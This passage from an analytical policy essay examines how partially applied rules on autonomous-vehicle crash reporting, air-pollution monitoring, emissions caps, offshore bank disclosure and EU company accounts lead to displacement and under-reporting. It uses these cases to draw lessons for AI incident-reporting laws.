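Uber's move was displacement, since the rule led the same cars to leave a covered state for an uncovered one. For those 16 cars, the displacement rate was at or near 1. But they moved because of the permit requirement and the loss of their registrations, not because of NHTSA's order, which did not yet exist. The application fee was only $150, and about 20 other companies had permits, so cost is a poor explanation. Uber said it objected on principle to a rule it thought didn't apply. A permit would also have required Uber to publish its disengagements, which might have been embarrassing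 for a young programme, but Uber did not give that as its reason.

The move out of California was also partly temporary. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and returned to San Francisco while continuing to test in Arizona. In March 2018 one of its cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. California's permit probably would not have prevented her death, because by then the state had allowed Uber to test the same kind of car, also with a safety driver. Even so, people often blame her death on Arizona's light regulation.

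A company that made the same move today would avoid California's permits and disengagement reports but would still have to file federal crash reports, because NHTSA's order applies on public roads nationwide.

### Unequal instrumentation

NHTSA's first release of crash data, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes with driver assistance on, of which Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. It also listed 130 crashes of automated vehicles, of which the robotaxi company Waymo had reported 62. According to the Associated Press, about 830,000 Teslas and six million Hondas had driver assistance. That is 33 reports per 100,000 Teslas and 1.5 per 100,000 Hondas, a 22-fold difference.

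Real crashes and how often people used the systems may each explain part of this gap. But the two companies also learned about crashes in different ways. Teslas can send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Honda said its reports relied on unverified statements by customers.

The duty to report a crash begins when a company receives "notice" of it, which NHTSA defines broadly to include media reports, lawsuits and unproven allegations. But the agency warns that most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA therefore cautions against treating the reports as statistically representative. It also doesn't adjust them for mileage, which companies don't have to supply. It calls the reporting order an early-warning mechanism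 that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

Such a comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose two fleets each drive 100 million miles with driver assistance on. Fleet A's cars transmit crash data, so its maker learns of 95% of reportable crashes. Fleet B's maker waits for complaints and learns of 20%.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reportable crashes | 40 | 60 |
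| Share the maker learns of | 95% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 38 | 12 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Fleet A looks more than three times as dangerous as Fleet B, although its true crash rate is a third lower. Adjusting for mileage would not correct this, because both fleets drove the same distance. If Fleet B's maker installed better equipment and learned of 80% of the fleet's crashes, its reports would rise from 12 to 48 even though the number of crashes stayed the same.

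Unequal instrumentation can also hide displacement. Suppose bad publicity about Fleet A persuades some drivers to switch to Fleet B, and the 20 million miles they drive now have B's crash rate. Fleet A now has 32 crashes and reports about 30, while Fleet B has 72 and reports about 14. Actual crashes have risen from 100 to 104, but reports have fallen from 50 to about 45, so an official who relied on the reports would think safety had improved.

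Comparisons between the two classes need the same caution. NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year from automated driving and 3,704 from driver assistance, even though millions of cars have Level 2 systems. Of the automated-driving reports, 2,615 are monthly reports of minor crashes, which the order doesn't require for driver assistance. Without them, the total is 2,810, which is below the driver-assistance figure and still includes crashes reportable only because of a tow-away. The agency also expects companies to update 9% of five-day reports on driver assistance but 4% of those on automated driving, perhaps because makers of automated systems usually know more about a crash from the start.

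### Reporting duties and other causes

Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they know about, which gives them some reason not to collect crash data. If a manufacturer removed the equipment that transmits this data, it would have fewer crashes to report, and its cars would look safer in the published figures. No company is known to have done this because of the order. Crash data helps companies improve their software and defend themselves in court, and robotaxi operators need to know where their cars are and what has happened to them. Carmakers' equipment also differed before the order was issued in 2021.

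The timing also makes it less likely that the reporting duty caused the other changes. Uber left California more than four years before NHTSA issued its order, and Tesla was already selling Autopilot as driver assistance. A later company could still have chosen Level 2 partly to file fewer reports, but it would also have had technical and commercial reasons. A system that relies on a human driver can go on sale before it can handle every situation, and it leaves more of the responsibility with the customer. NHTSA can't compare crash reporting before and after the order in any detail, because its earlier sources of timely crash notifications were limited and inconsistent between companies.

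There is better evidence of under-reporting. In 2024 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to pay $1.5 million after omitting from its reports that a car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The order covered both companies, and neither case involved moving cars or changing their class.

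The maximum federal penalty is much larger than Cruise's, at $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series. Even so, Cruise suffered more from losing its permits. California suspended them in October 2023, three weeks after the crash, and within days the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. A company choosing where to test has more reason to worry about a state's power to suspend its permits than about federal crash reports, which it must file in every state.

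## Air pollution rules that cover some days and some plants

NHTSA can't tell how many crashes its reports leave out, because nobody keeps a separate record of the same driving. Air pollution is easier to check because satellites pass over the United States every day, whether or not a monitor on the ground is running. Economists have used satellite data to study pollution at times and places the official monitors don't cover. The evidence that people respond to partial coverage is therefore much stronger for air pollution than in the AI cases, although some of the responses are not displacement.

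### The one-in-six-day calendar

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, tiny airborne particles that damage the heart and lungs. Each year it uses monitor readings to decide which counties meet the limits. Factories in a county that fails face more inspections and larger fines, new plants there must install the cleanest technology whatever it costs, and the state can lose federal highway money.

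Most particulate monitors in the 2000s drew air through a filter, which a technician had to collect and a laboratory had to weigh. The EPA estimated that running a monitor cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled every day and about $21,000 if it sampled one day in six. The agency therefore let many sites sample one day in six, and published the dates for the whole country before each year began. Zou (2021) asked in *Unwatched Pollution* whether the air was dirtier on the other five days.

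The monitors are off on those days, so Zou used a NASA satellite instrument that estimates the amount of particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. It takes a reading for each 10-by-10-kilometre square at about 10:30 every morning. He matched the readings for 2001 to 2013 to 1,193 sites in 563 counties. A six-day cycle doesn't line up with weekends or the weather, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored days is enough to detect a response to the monitoring schedule.

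Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level across the five unmonitored days and dipped only on the monitored day.

The gap varied widely around this average. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle reading for the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and disappeared when the county was far below the limit. Suppose a site averages 14.5 micrograms on monitored days and 7% more, about 15.5, on the others. Its true average is about 15.3, over the limit, but the monitor records 14.5 and the county passes. This example assumes the gap lasts all year, and most counties were never this close to the limit.

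Zou then looked for the same six-day pattern in places where nobody had a reason to produce it. He found none around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same calendar but for which there was no legal limit to enforce. He also examined 490 sites that had closed. The gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although the national calendar continued. This last check is the most persuasive because it compares each place with itself.

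If factories had been moving dirty work from monitored to unmonitored days, pollution on the unmonitored days should have fallen after the monitors closed. It barely changed, while pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. So polluters seem to have cut back briefly when the monitor was on, without making up for it afterwards. In the net-effect formula, the displacement rate between days was close to zero. The monitoring schedule made the air slightly cleaner one day in six but distorted the pollution record, because the EPA treated these unusually clean days as typical and may have spared some counties the stricter rules they needed.

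It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory has little influence over a county's average, and its managers rarely see last month's readings. Local air agencies do see them, and Zou found a sign of their involvement in the public warnings that cities issue when they expect bad air. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy, and an earlier study found that they reduced traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3 to 3.5%. Zou analysed 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013. The chance of a warning was about 1% on an average day and about a tenth higher on monitored days. The difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, but bad air doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it.

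The warnings don't show that officials also asked factories to cut back. But Zou found that counties with many wood-product manufacturers or mines were more likely to have large gaps. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can postpone work for a day at little cost, whereas coal power stations often run around the clock. This county-level correlation is consistent with factories taking part, but it doesn't identify any that did.

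### Monitors that stopped before bad air

Polluters had to work around a monitoring schedule set by someone else. State and local agencies can leave some days unsampled, because they run the monitors whose readings determine whether their own counties meet the standards. The EPA typically requires a monitor to deliver 75% of its scheduled samples each quarter, so a daily monitor can miss about 22 days. The EPA generally ignores the missing days instead of filling them with high values.

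*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a suspicious gap in air pollution monitoring in New Jersey. In September 2013, a politically motivated closure of lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams. A nearby monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse stopped three days before the lanes closed and recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Because the gap began before the closure, it is weaker evidence of a deliberate shutdown than the overlap alone would suggest.

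A better test is whether the monitor regularly stopped when officials expected bad air. Agencies base their public pollution alerts on their own forecasts, so an alert marks a day when they expected bad air. Mu and colleagues examined the monitor's record for 30 days on either side of 21 alerts in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014. Away from the alerts, the monitor produced a reading on 88% of scheduled days. On the day of an alert and the day before, the figure was 28.6 percentage points lower. Over the week around an alert, it was 10 points lower. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these shuffles produced a weekly change as large as the real one.

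They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. Chance alone would flag about 5%, or 68, so a flag is a reason to look at a monitor more closely and doesn't prove that anyone switched it off on purpose. The locations of the flagged monitors are stronger evidence, because equipment that broke down at random wouldn't cluster as these did. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of them. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors and very few flags. Monitors in counties that were violating the limits were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, as one would expect if agencies were trying to avoid penalties.

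EPA officials offered Mu and colleagues a more charitable explanation, that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. That could explain readings that go missing some days ahead, but the Jersey City monitor was also unusually likely to be off on the day of the alert, when maintenance should have been finished. The researchers also couldn't use the weather to predict when readings would go missing. None of this rules out clumsy maintenance at a particular site. Whatever the reason for the gaps, they make the air look cleaner than it was. Mu and colleagues estimated the missing fine-particle readings at the flagged monitors and found that 23% would have been above 15 micrograms, the annual limit, and 2.7% above 35, the daily limit.

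These cases resemble under-reporting rather than displacement, because no pollution moved. However, an agency that stays within its 25% allowance may not be breaking any rule. Developers have similar control over AI incident reports, since they decide how thoroughly to search their own logs.

### The inspector general's report

In September 2025 the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published its own analysis, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, which covers 1,187 fine-particle sites from 2014 to 2020. Instead of raw satellite readings, the inspectors used daily pollution estimates for each square kilometre, modelled from satellite data, weather records and ground readings. Their results agree with Zou's general conclusion but differ in the details.

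| Site's schedule | Zou: extra pollution on unmonitored days, 2001–2013 | Inspector general: extra pollution when the site was off, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | None | About 4% |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |

The findings in the first row don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Zou tested whether pollution near daily sites followed the six-day calendar and found that it didn't. The inspectors tested whether pollution was higher on days when a daily site had failed to operate, which is closer to what Mu and colleagues asked.

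The disagreement about one-in-three-day sites is harder to explain. Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor, while the inspectors' one-in-three-day sites had no daily monitor alongside them, so the two samples may differ in how easy the schedule was to exploit. The two studies also cover different periods and use different pollution data. Unlike satellite readings, the inspectors' model uses data from ground monitors, so it isn't fully independent of the network being checked. The 9% figure therefore needs confirmation before anyone treats it as the size of the problem.

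The inspectors also examined 877 sites one at a time. Air was significantly worse when the site was off at 151 of the 423 sites that had operated intermittently (35.7%) and at 22 of the 609 that had operated daily (3.6%). At one site in California, the average difference was 13.5 micrograms, more than the annual limit of 9 that the EPA set in 2024. Some other sites had cleaner air when they were off, and the 35.7% is not adjusted for them.

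The EPA Office of Inspector General says that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site" and describes them as evidence of a risk. But the gap between monitored and unmonitored days matters even if no one intended it. When the inspectors took it into account, 18% of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days went from meeting the limits to failing them.

They do describe one company that may have acted deliberately. In 2017, Texas was sending it readings from a nearby state air monitor every five minutes. According to a national news organisation, the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep the monitor's readings down. Oklahoma had given another of the company's plants the same access, but withdrew it after hearing a similar allegation. A polluter with live data can react when the reading is getting too high without knowing the sampling schedule, so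 sampling every day would not prevent this.

The inspectors recommended that the EPA stop publishing the calendar and send it only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. The EPA has done so, and has also agreed to screen sites regularly against other pollution data. Withholding the calendar will help if factories were reading it on their own, but much less if local governments were coordinating the response, since they still receive the dates. Zou had raised this doubt about secret schedules four years earlier.

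### Cleaning the air around the monitor

China's experience suggests that fixing one weakness in a monitoring system can lead officials to exploit another. Chinese local governments used to run the stations that measured their own performance. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, a study of the switch to automatic monitors, found that reported levels of PM10, a coarser class of particles, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed there. Actual pollution can't have risen that much overnight in one city after another, so the earlier figures were probably too low.

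Automation made it harder for local officials to alter the readings, which gave them a reason to reduce pollution near the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to show that pollution close to the monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away after automation.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly set out measures for the area around a monitor, such as traffic restrictions, dust suppression and limits on burning coal. The researchers also found that a satellite measure of industrial heat fell by 10.1%, which suggests that some factories cut production. The response was stronger in cities that had pollution targets and where officials had better prospects of promotion.

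The 3.2% is a difference between two places, so it doesn't show how much pollution moved. If the air near the monitors improved by 3.2% and nothing changed elsewhere, people living nearby benefited and nobody was worse off. If the air improved by 1.6% near the monitors and worsened by 1.6% farther out, because trucks took another route or factories shifted their work, the comparison would give about the same figure. Either way, the monitors became a poorer guide to the whole city's air, as HKUST notes.

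China later handed its monitoring stations to outside firms that the central government selected. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firm assigned to monitor them. The purchases could have been ordinary business, but a firm that depends on a city for contracts has a reason not to embarrass it. AI developers that hire outside evaluators create a similar conflict of interest.

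### Power stations outside the rule

When rules cover only some places, businesses can move production to places that are exempt. In Fowlie's simulation of California's electricity market, a cap that exempted out-of-state power stations cut emissions by about a third as much as a cap without the exemption, at more than twice the cost per ton.

According to an earlier version of her paper, a complete cap would reduce total emissions by 9 to 10%, and a partial one by about 3%. Under the partial cap, producers in California would cut their emissions considerably, but producers outside the state would increase theirs enough to cancel 62 to 65% of the cut. This percentage corresponds to d·k, the displacement rate multiplied by the relative harm.

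The mechanism is simple. A power station that has to pay for its emissions becomes more expensive to run, so it produces less. The price of electricity rises, and the exempt producers expand to take advantage of it. In the simplest version of Fowlie's model, where every firm chooses its output in response to the others, her equations imply that the exempt firms replace a predictable share of the lost production:

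d = N₀ / (N₀ + 1),

where N₀ is the number of exempt firms. A single exempt firm replaces half of what the covered firms give up, and nine exempt firms replace 90%. If there is one exempt firm and it emits twice as much per unit, then d·k = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the rule achieves nothing. The number of competitors outside a rule therefore matters as well as how dirty they are.

Two features of the simulation raise the estimate. Electricity from one power station is a perfect substitute for electricity from another, which is true of few other products. The model also covers only the short run, in which a station can reduce its emissions only by generating less. An AI developer with a safety duty usually has more options, because it can add safeguards to a model without serving fewer customers.

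Fowlie also shows that a partial rule can sometimes be better for society than a complete one. Large electricity producers may hold back output to keep prices high, so that less efficient firms produce too much or more efficient firms produce too little. If the exempt firms are the more efficient ones, moving production to them saves money, and the saving can outweigh the harm from the extra pollution. In her simulation of California, the partial cap instead made the existing inefficiency worse.

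### Companies with plants on both sides

Fowlie's result comes from a model, whereas Samy Soliman's *Intrafirm Leakage* (2020) measured what companies did after a real rule changed. In 2004 the EPA tightened its limit on ozone, a gas that forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, and 207 counties came under stricter regulation. A company with a factory in one of those counties might own another in a county without the stricter regulation.

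Samy Soliman combined an official inventory of factory emissions with the financial accounts of publicly listed companies. Among factories in unregulated counties, he compared those whose owners also had a regulated factory with those whose owners did not. If the regulation led companies to move production to their unregulated factories, emissions should have risen in the first group relative to the second.

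Companies increased emissions at their existing factories in unregulated counties and opened or moved factories there. Together, these increases fully offset the cuts at their regulated factories, so d·k was at least about 1 for the companies in the study. The most productive companies relocated, while the least productive closed their regulated factories without relocating.

Emissions shifted only where one factory could make another's products. Companies whose products are easy to transport moved their emissions, but makers of goods that are costly to ship, such as cement, didn't. The receiving factory also had to be in the same industry. The Chinese conglomerates that moved 40% of their lost output to sister companies faced the same limit, which makes it more likely that substitution between factories explains both results.

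An earlier study of particulate rules by Gibson found much less leakage within companies than Samy Soliman did. Soliman suggests this is because ozone rules are more disruptive and because he identified factory owners more accurately. Accurate ownership data matters for measuring displacement, because a transfer between a company's subsidiaries looks like unrelated growth if a database lists them as separate businesses. Soliman's results apply only to listed companies. Privately owned factories didn't change their emissions in response to the regulation, so the offset for industry as a whole could be smaller.

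Whether the rule succeeded depends on its purpose. It probably helped bring the most polluted counties down to a tolerable level, but these companies contributed nothing to reducing emissions across the country, because they added as many tons elsewhere as they cut. The emissions moved to cleaner counties, where an extra ton may do less harm. By 2015 the difference in ozone between the newly regulated counties and those never regulated had largely disappeared, and two thirds of the newly regulated counties met the limit again.

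### Fines that improve other plants

Enforcement against one factory can also make others cleaner. Studies of water and air pollution in the 2000s found that after regulators acted against a plant, compliance at neighbouring plants improved almost as much as at the plant itself. The usual explanation is that managers hear about the penalty and conclude that the regulator is serious about enforcement.

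In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017) tested this explanation against the leakage that Fowlie describes. They used monthly records for several hundred large American manufacturers regulated under the Clean Water Act, which individual states enforce. After a state penalised one plant, other plants in that state discharged less pollution, including plants in unrelated industries. But plants in the same industry and region as the penalised plant, under a different regulator, discharged more. Their owners had no new reason to fear a fine, and a competitor's plant had just become more expensive to run.

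Which effect dominates depends on whether the two plants share a regulator and whether they share customers.

| | Plants compete for customers | Plants don't compete |
|---|---|---|
| Same regulator | The two effects conflict; in the data, fear of the regulator won and pollution fell | Pollution falls |
| Different regulator | Pollution rises | Little reason for any change |

Even the effect in the left-hand cell of the first row could be reversed. If a regulator has few inspectors and a big case takes up all their time, other plants may reasonably conclude that they are less likely to be caught. Evans and colleagues found no sign that this effect dominated in their data.

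By their rough calculation, increased discharges outside a state cancel up to 70% of the reductions at other plants inside it. If a fine led those other plants to discharge 100 tons less, plants across the border would discharge up to 70 tons more, for a net reduction of at least 30 tons, plus whatever the fined plant itself cuts. Stronger enforcement was therefore worthwhile despite the leakage.

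This result doesn't directly apply to activities that a rule exempts. Every plant that Evans and colleagues studied was subject to the Clean Water Act, so its managers could imagine being fined next. An exempt power station can't be fined under the rule, and it may gain customers from a covered station that is. If California fined an AI developer for failing to report an incident, other developers under the same law would have good reason to check their own procedures. A company that only hosts downloaded models has no reporting duty under that law, so the fine would give it much less reason to change.

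## Financial disclosure: foreign bank accounts and company accounts

The Clean Water Act limits what a factory may discharge, whereas an incident reporting law only requires information. Financial disclosure rules are closer to incident reporting. People may keep money in Switzerland, and companies may earn any amount, as long as they report it to the tax office or the public. Governments have extended the reporting of foreign bank accounts several times since 2009, and economists have measured where the money went.

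### Treaties between pairs of countries

French banks automatically report their customers' investment income to the French tax office, but in 2009 Swiss banks did not, so a French customer could leave income from a Swiss account undeclared. That April the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third were with other havens and did not help non-haven countries collect tax.

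The treaties were weak because a government could request information only about a named taxpayer it already had documented reasons to suspect. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The treaties also covered only some countries. After France reached an agreement with Switzerland, tapes emerged of a wealth manager suggesting that one of France's richest people move $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after the press reported on the tapes.

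Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested whether other depositors did what the wealth manager had suggested. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics worldwide, gave them confidential quarterly figures, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens. They compared, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the treaty with the deposits of country pairs that had no treaty.

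A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3.5% of the time. The figures include deposits of multinational companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%, so most of their money stayed where it was.

Most of the money that left went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, and had no effect on their deposits in havens that did. Total haven deposits stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, grew by 60%, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%.

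The results give a rough estimate of displacement. Suppose a country's residents hold $100 billion in havens, of which $10 billion is in Switzerland. In the version of the model that weights treaties by the money they cover, a treaty with Switzerland cuts the Swiss deposits by about 14%, or $1.4 billion. Deposits in the other havens rise by about 1.2%, or $1.1 billion. The displacement rate, which is the rise in the other havens divided by the fall in Switzerland, is then about 0.8. The statistical uncertainty in the 1.2% alone is consistent with any rate from about zero to 1.7.

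Johannesen and Zucman also checked deposits that banks hold with each other, which are unrelated to personal tax. The treaties had no effect on these deposits, so a general decline in banking in the more cooperative havens is an unlikely explanation. But when they controlled for separate yearly shocks in every country and every haven at once, they still found the fall in covered deposits and could no longer detect the shifting.

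An undeclared deposit costs the French treasury about as much in Singapore as in Zurich, so k, the relative harm, is close to 1. With a displacement rate of 0.8, only about a fifth of the apparent reduction was real. The treaties also don't appear to have led people to declare the money they kept in Switzerland, since the share of Swiss interest that Europeans declared rose no faster in countries with a treaty than in those without, and it remained at 10 to 20%.

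### Automatic exchange and the country that stayed out

In 2014 the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on a stronger system called the Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify accounts belonging to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax office, which sends the information to the owner's home country every year, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), 118 tax administrations were participating by 2022 and the system covered about €12.6 trillion. The United States, the world's largest financial centre, did not join and runs its own system, under which foreign banks report on American customers.

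Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimate that the standard reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5%. They used figures from the Bank for International Settlements from the end of 2014 to the autumn of 2017, and compared havens with other countries, where the standard should not have reduced deposits. In an earlier draft (2018), they estimated a fall of 11.9%.

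This kind of comparison can exaggerate the fall in haven deposits if money moves from the havens to the comparison countries. Suppose each group holds $100 billion, and $6 billion moves from the havens to the other countries. The havens now hold $94 billion, 11% less than the other countries' $106 billion, although only 6% of the havens' deposits left. The exaggeration is smaller if the other countries start with much more money.

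Some covered deposits may have moved to American banks, because Casi and colleagues found that the United States had become an attractive location for foreign deposits. Their draft had said more cautiously that it "seems to emerge" as one. The 11.5% is how much covered deposits fell. Calculating a displacement rate would also require the dollar amount that moved to American banks because of the standard.

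Whatever that amount was, many people who kept their money in havens had to start paying tax on it. Parrinello reports that total offshore wealth has not fallen since the standard began, but that in Denmark automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of the offshore tax gap. Total haven wealth was also stable after the earlier treaties, when money was mostly moving from one haven to another. So a stable total doesn't show whether a disclosure rule is failing, since it can mean either that money moved between havens or that people left it in place because they had begun to comply.

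Denmark has a capable tax office, and other countries may do less with the same information. The effect also depends on how strictly the havens enforce the rules. Parrinello cites research finding that strict enforcement in a haven increased the money people brought home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response, since it gave people little reason to comply or to move their money elsewhere.

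### Money that became property

The Common Reporting Standard covers bank accounts, shares and bonds, but not houses. Someone who wanted to keep their wealth hidden could therefore sell their shares and buy a London flat through an offshore company. Such purchases were already common, and about 90% of property purchases by foreign companies in England and Wales involved companies registered in tax havens.

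*Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) uses the Land Registry's list of every property bought by a foreign company in England and Wales. The list shows where each company is registered but not who owns it, so the paper also uses the Panama Papers and other leaked records, which show that people from different parts of the world favour different havens. It classes a haven as highly exposed if more than 75% of its company owners came from countries that adopted the standard early.

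Property purchases from the more and less exposed havens followed almost the same path for 14 years. Just after countries committed to the standard, purchases from the more exposed havens rose sharply and the two paths diverged. The researchers could identify the real owners in almost 4% of purchases. Among these owners, people from countries joining the standard bought significantly more than people from other countries. Many of them lived in Britain and bought British property through a foreign company.

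British tax changes are a poor alternative explanation. From 2012 the government gradually removed the tax advantages of owning a home through an offshore company, which should have discouraged these purchases.

In 2022 Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimated that the standard had brought £16–19 billion into property in England and Wales between 2013 and 2016. Extending the result to the rest of the world, they calculated that 24–27% of the money driven out of havens had gone into property. According to Bomare's *Working Papers* page, they have since revised the British figure to about $45 billion, well above the original even after currency conversion. Parrinello puts this at about 9% of the money that left havens in those years, which implies a total of roughly $500 billion.

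The displacement rate into British property alone is therefore about 0.09. The rate for property worldwide would be about 0.25, but that figure comes from the older estimate and extrapolates from one country. Both rates depend on predicted prices, because the Land Registry gave a price for only 36% of purchases. Neither includes deposits that went to the United States, so total displacement could be considerably higher.

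Hiding money in a British flat also does different harm from hiding it in an undeclared account. The owner still pays British tax on the purchase and on any rent, so the public loses less. But the tax goes to Britain, which may not be the country the owner was hiding the money from, and foreign demand can push up house prices for everyone else.

People started moving money into property before the standard took effect. A researcher who used 2015 as the baseline would count some of the displaced purchases as normal and underestimate the response. Fifty countries have agreed to exchange information about property. The agreement is due to take effect in 2027, and the first exchanges are expected in 2028, so owners who still want to stay hidden have time to make other arrangements.

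### Accounts with a new label

Some account holders can avoid a report without moving any money. Under the standard, a bank has to report the owners of a passive company, which mostly holds investments, but not those of an active company, which does real business. The customer declares which kind the company is when opening the account, and the bank is supposed to check. Parrinello points out that the bank may prefer not to look closely, since classifying the company as active saves work and keeps the customer.

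In figures from 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. About half of that wealth belonged to entities classed as active. Many of these are surely real businesses, so the figures measure how much wealth the active label shields from owner reporting, not how much people have mislabelled.

The duty to report can also pass to someone else. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man. The rules exempted the bank from reporting 81% of the wealth held by residents of participating countries. The duty fell instead on smaller entities, such as funds and trust companies, which had weaker reasons to comply. Some of these were controlled by the clients they were supposed to report on.

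Foreign tax offices received reports on only half of the wealth the bank had to report. Loopholes in the rules accounted for another 32%, and the remaining 18% or so appears to have been under-reporting. The bank's own reports therefore covered about 10% of the wealth (half of the 19% it had to report). The smaller entities may have reported part of the rest, and one bank can't represent the whole system, but the example shows how far actual coverage can fall below what a reader of the rules would expect. Bomare and Collin also found that clients who were more likely to be reported were closing their accounts in advance.

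Other people changed which country would receive the report. Some governments sell citizenship, occasionally for as little as $100,000, and a new passport can lead a bank to report an account to the wrong country. In research that Parrinello cites, deposits in tax havens from countries with such schemes rose by about 50% after the schemes began.

### Company accounts in Europe

Unlike bank reports, which go to tax offices, company accounts are open to everyone, including competitors. Since the 1980s, EU law has required limited-liability companies to publish full accounts, but it exempts small private firms. A firm typically qualifies for the exemption if it stays within two of three limits: about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees. Governments can set lower limits, which force more firms to publish full accounts.

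The same limit affects some industries much more than others. Suppose, to simplify, that one country exempts firms with up to 50 employees and its neighbour exempts those with up to 25. In an industry where most firms employ 30 or 40 people, nearly all must publish in the second country and almost none in the first. In an industry of five-person firms, the difference has no effect.

Breuer and Breuer (2022), in *Uneven Regulation and Economic Reallocation*, used this variation to study 34 industries in 26 countries up to 2015. For each industry, they applied each country's limits to a single Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes. Using the share of firms that actually had to publish would have been misleading, because prosperous industries have more large firms and some firms stay small to avoid the duty. They then compared industries within the same country and year, after removing trends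 that an industry shared across countries.

For each industry, the researchers calculated how many of its own firms had to publish accounts, and how many had to among its suppliers, customers and competitors, both at home and abroad. The outcome data came from OECD statistics. The table gives the estimates for suppliers.

| Change associated with 10 percentage points more firms publishing | In the industry itself | Among its suppliers |
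|---|---|---|
| Value added | −14% | +20% |
| Employees | −11% | +15% |
| Investment in fixed capital | −28% | +23% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because ten percentage points covers about twice as many firms in the supplier industries. Halving the 20% to adjust for this gives a gain of 10% against a loss of 14%, or a crude displacement rate of 0.7. Breuer and Breuer also estimated the overall effect on an industry's output without separating the two influences, and found it slightly negative and statistically insignificant. The duty seems to have shifted business elsewhere much more than it changed the total.

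The losses in the first column are less certain than the gains in the second. An industry and its suppliers usually face similar rules, so the effects of the two sets of rules are hard to separate, and the estimated losses were often not statistically significant. Breuer and Breuer give more weight to the similar size of the losses across many tests. They also found the same pattern in a different reform, when countries introduced online registers at different times, making accounts easier to obtain.

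The gains were largest in industries whose products are easy to trade and imitate, and in nearby countries and those with a similar language. This suggests that rivals learned from the published accounts which markets were profitable. Firms that did not have to publish accounts benefited from keeping their own figures private and from reading those that others published. By the researchers' rough calculation, Germany, with its high exemption limits, gained activity at the expense of countries such as France.

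Firms may have responded partly by avoiding coverage. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of firms that should have been covered raised the share above the limits by only about six to eight points. Breuer and Breuer cite other studies in which firms kept their size below a limit or changed their legal form.

### What carries over to AI

The high displacement rate for bank deposits is weak evidence about whether frontier laboratories will relocate. A depositor can send money from Zurich to Singapore with one instruction, but a laboratory would have to move researchers, computers and power supplies. It might also gain nothing by moving, since the EU's rules can apply to American companies that offer models in Europe. New investment is easier to redirect, and in Breuer and Breuer's estimates capital responded more strongly than employment. But a safety report would have to cost far more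 than it does today to affect where a company builds a billion-dollar data centre.

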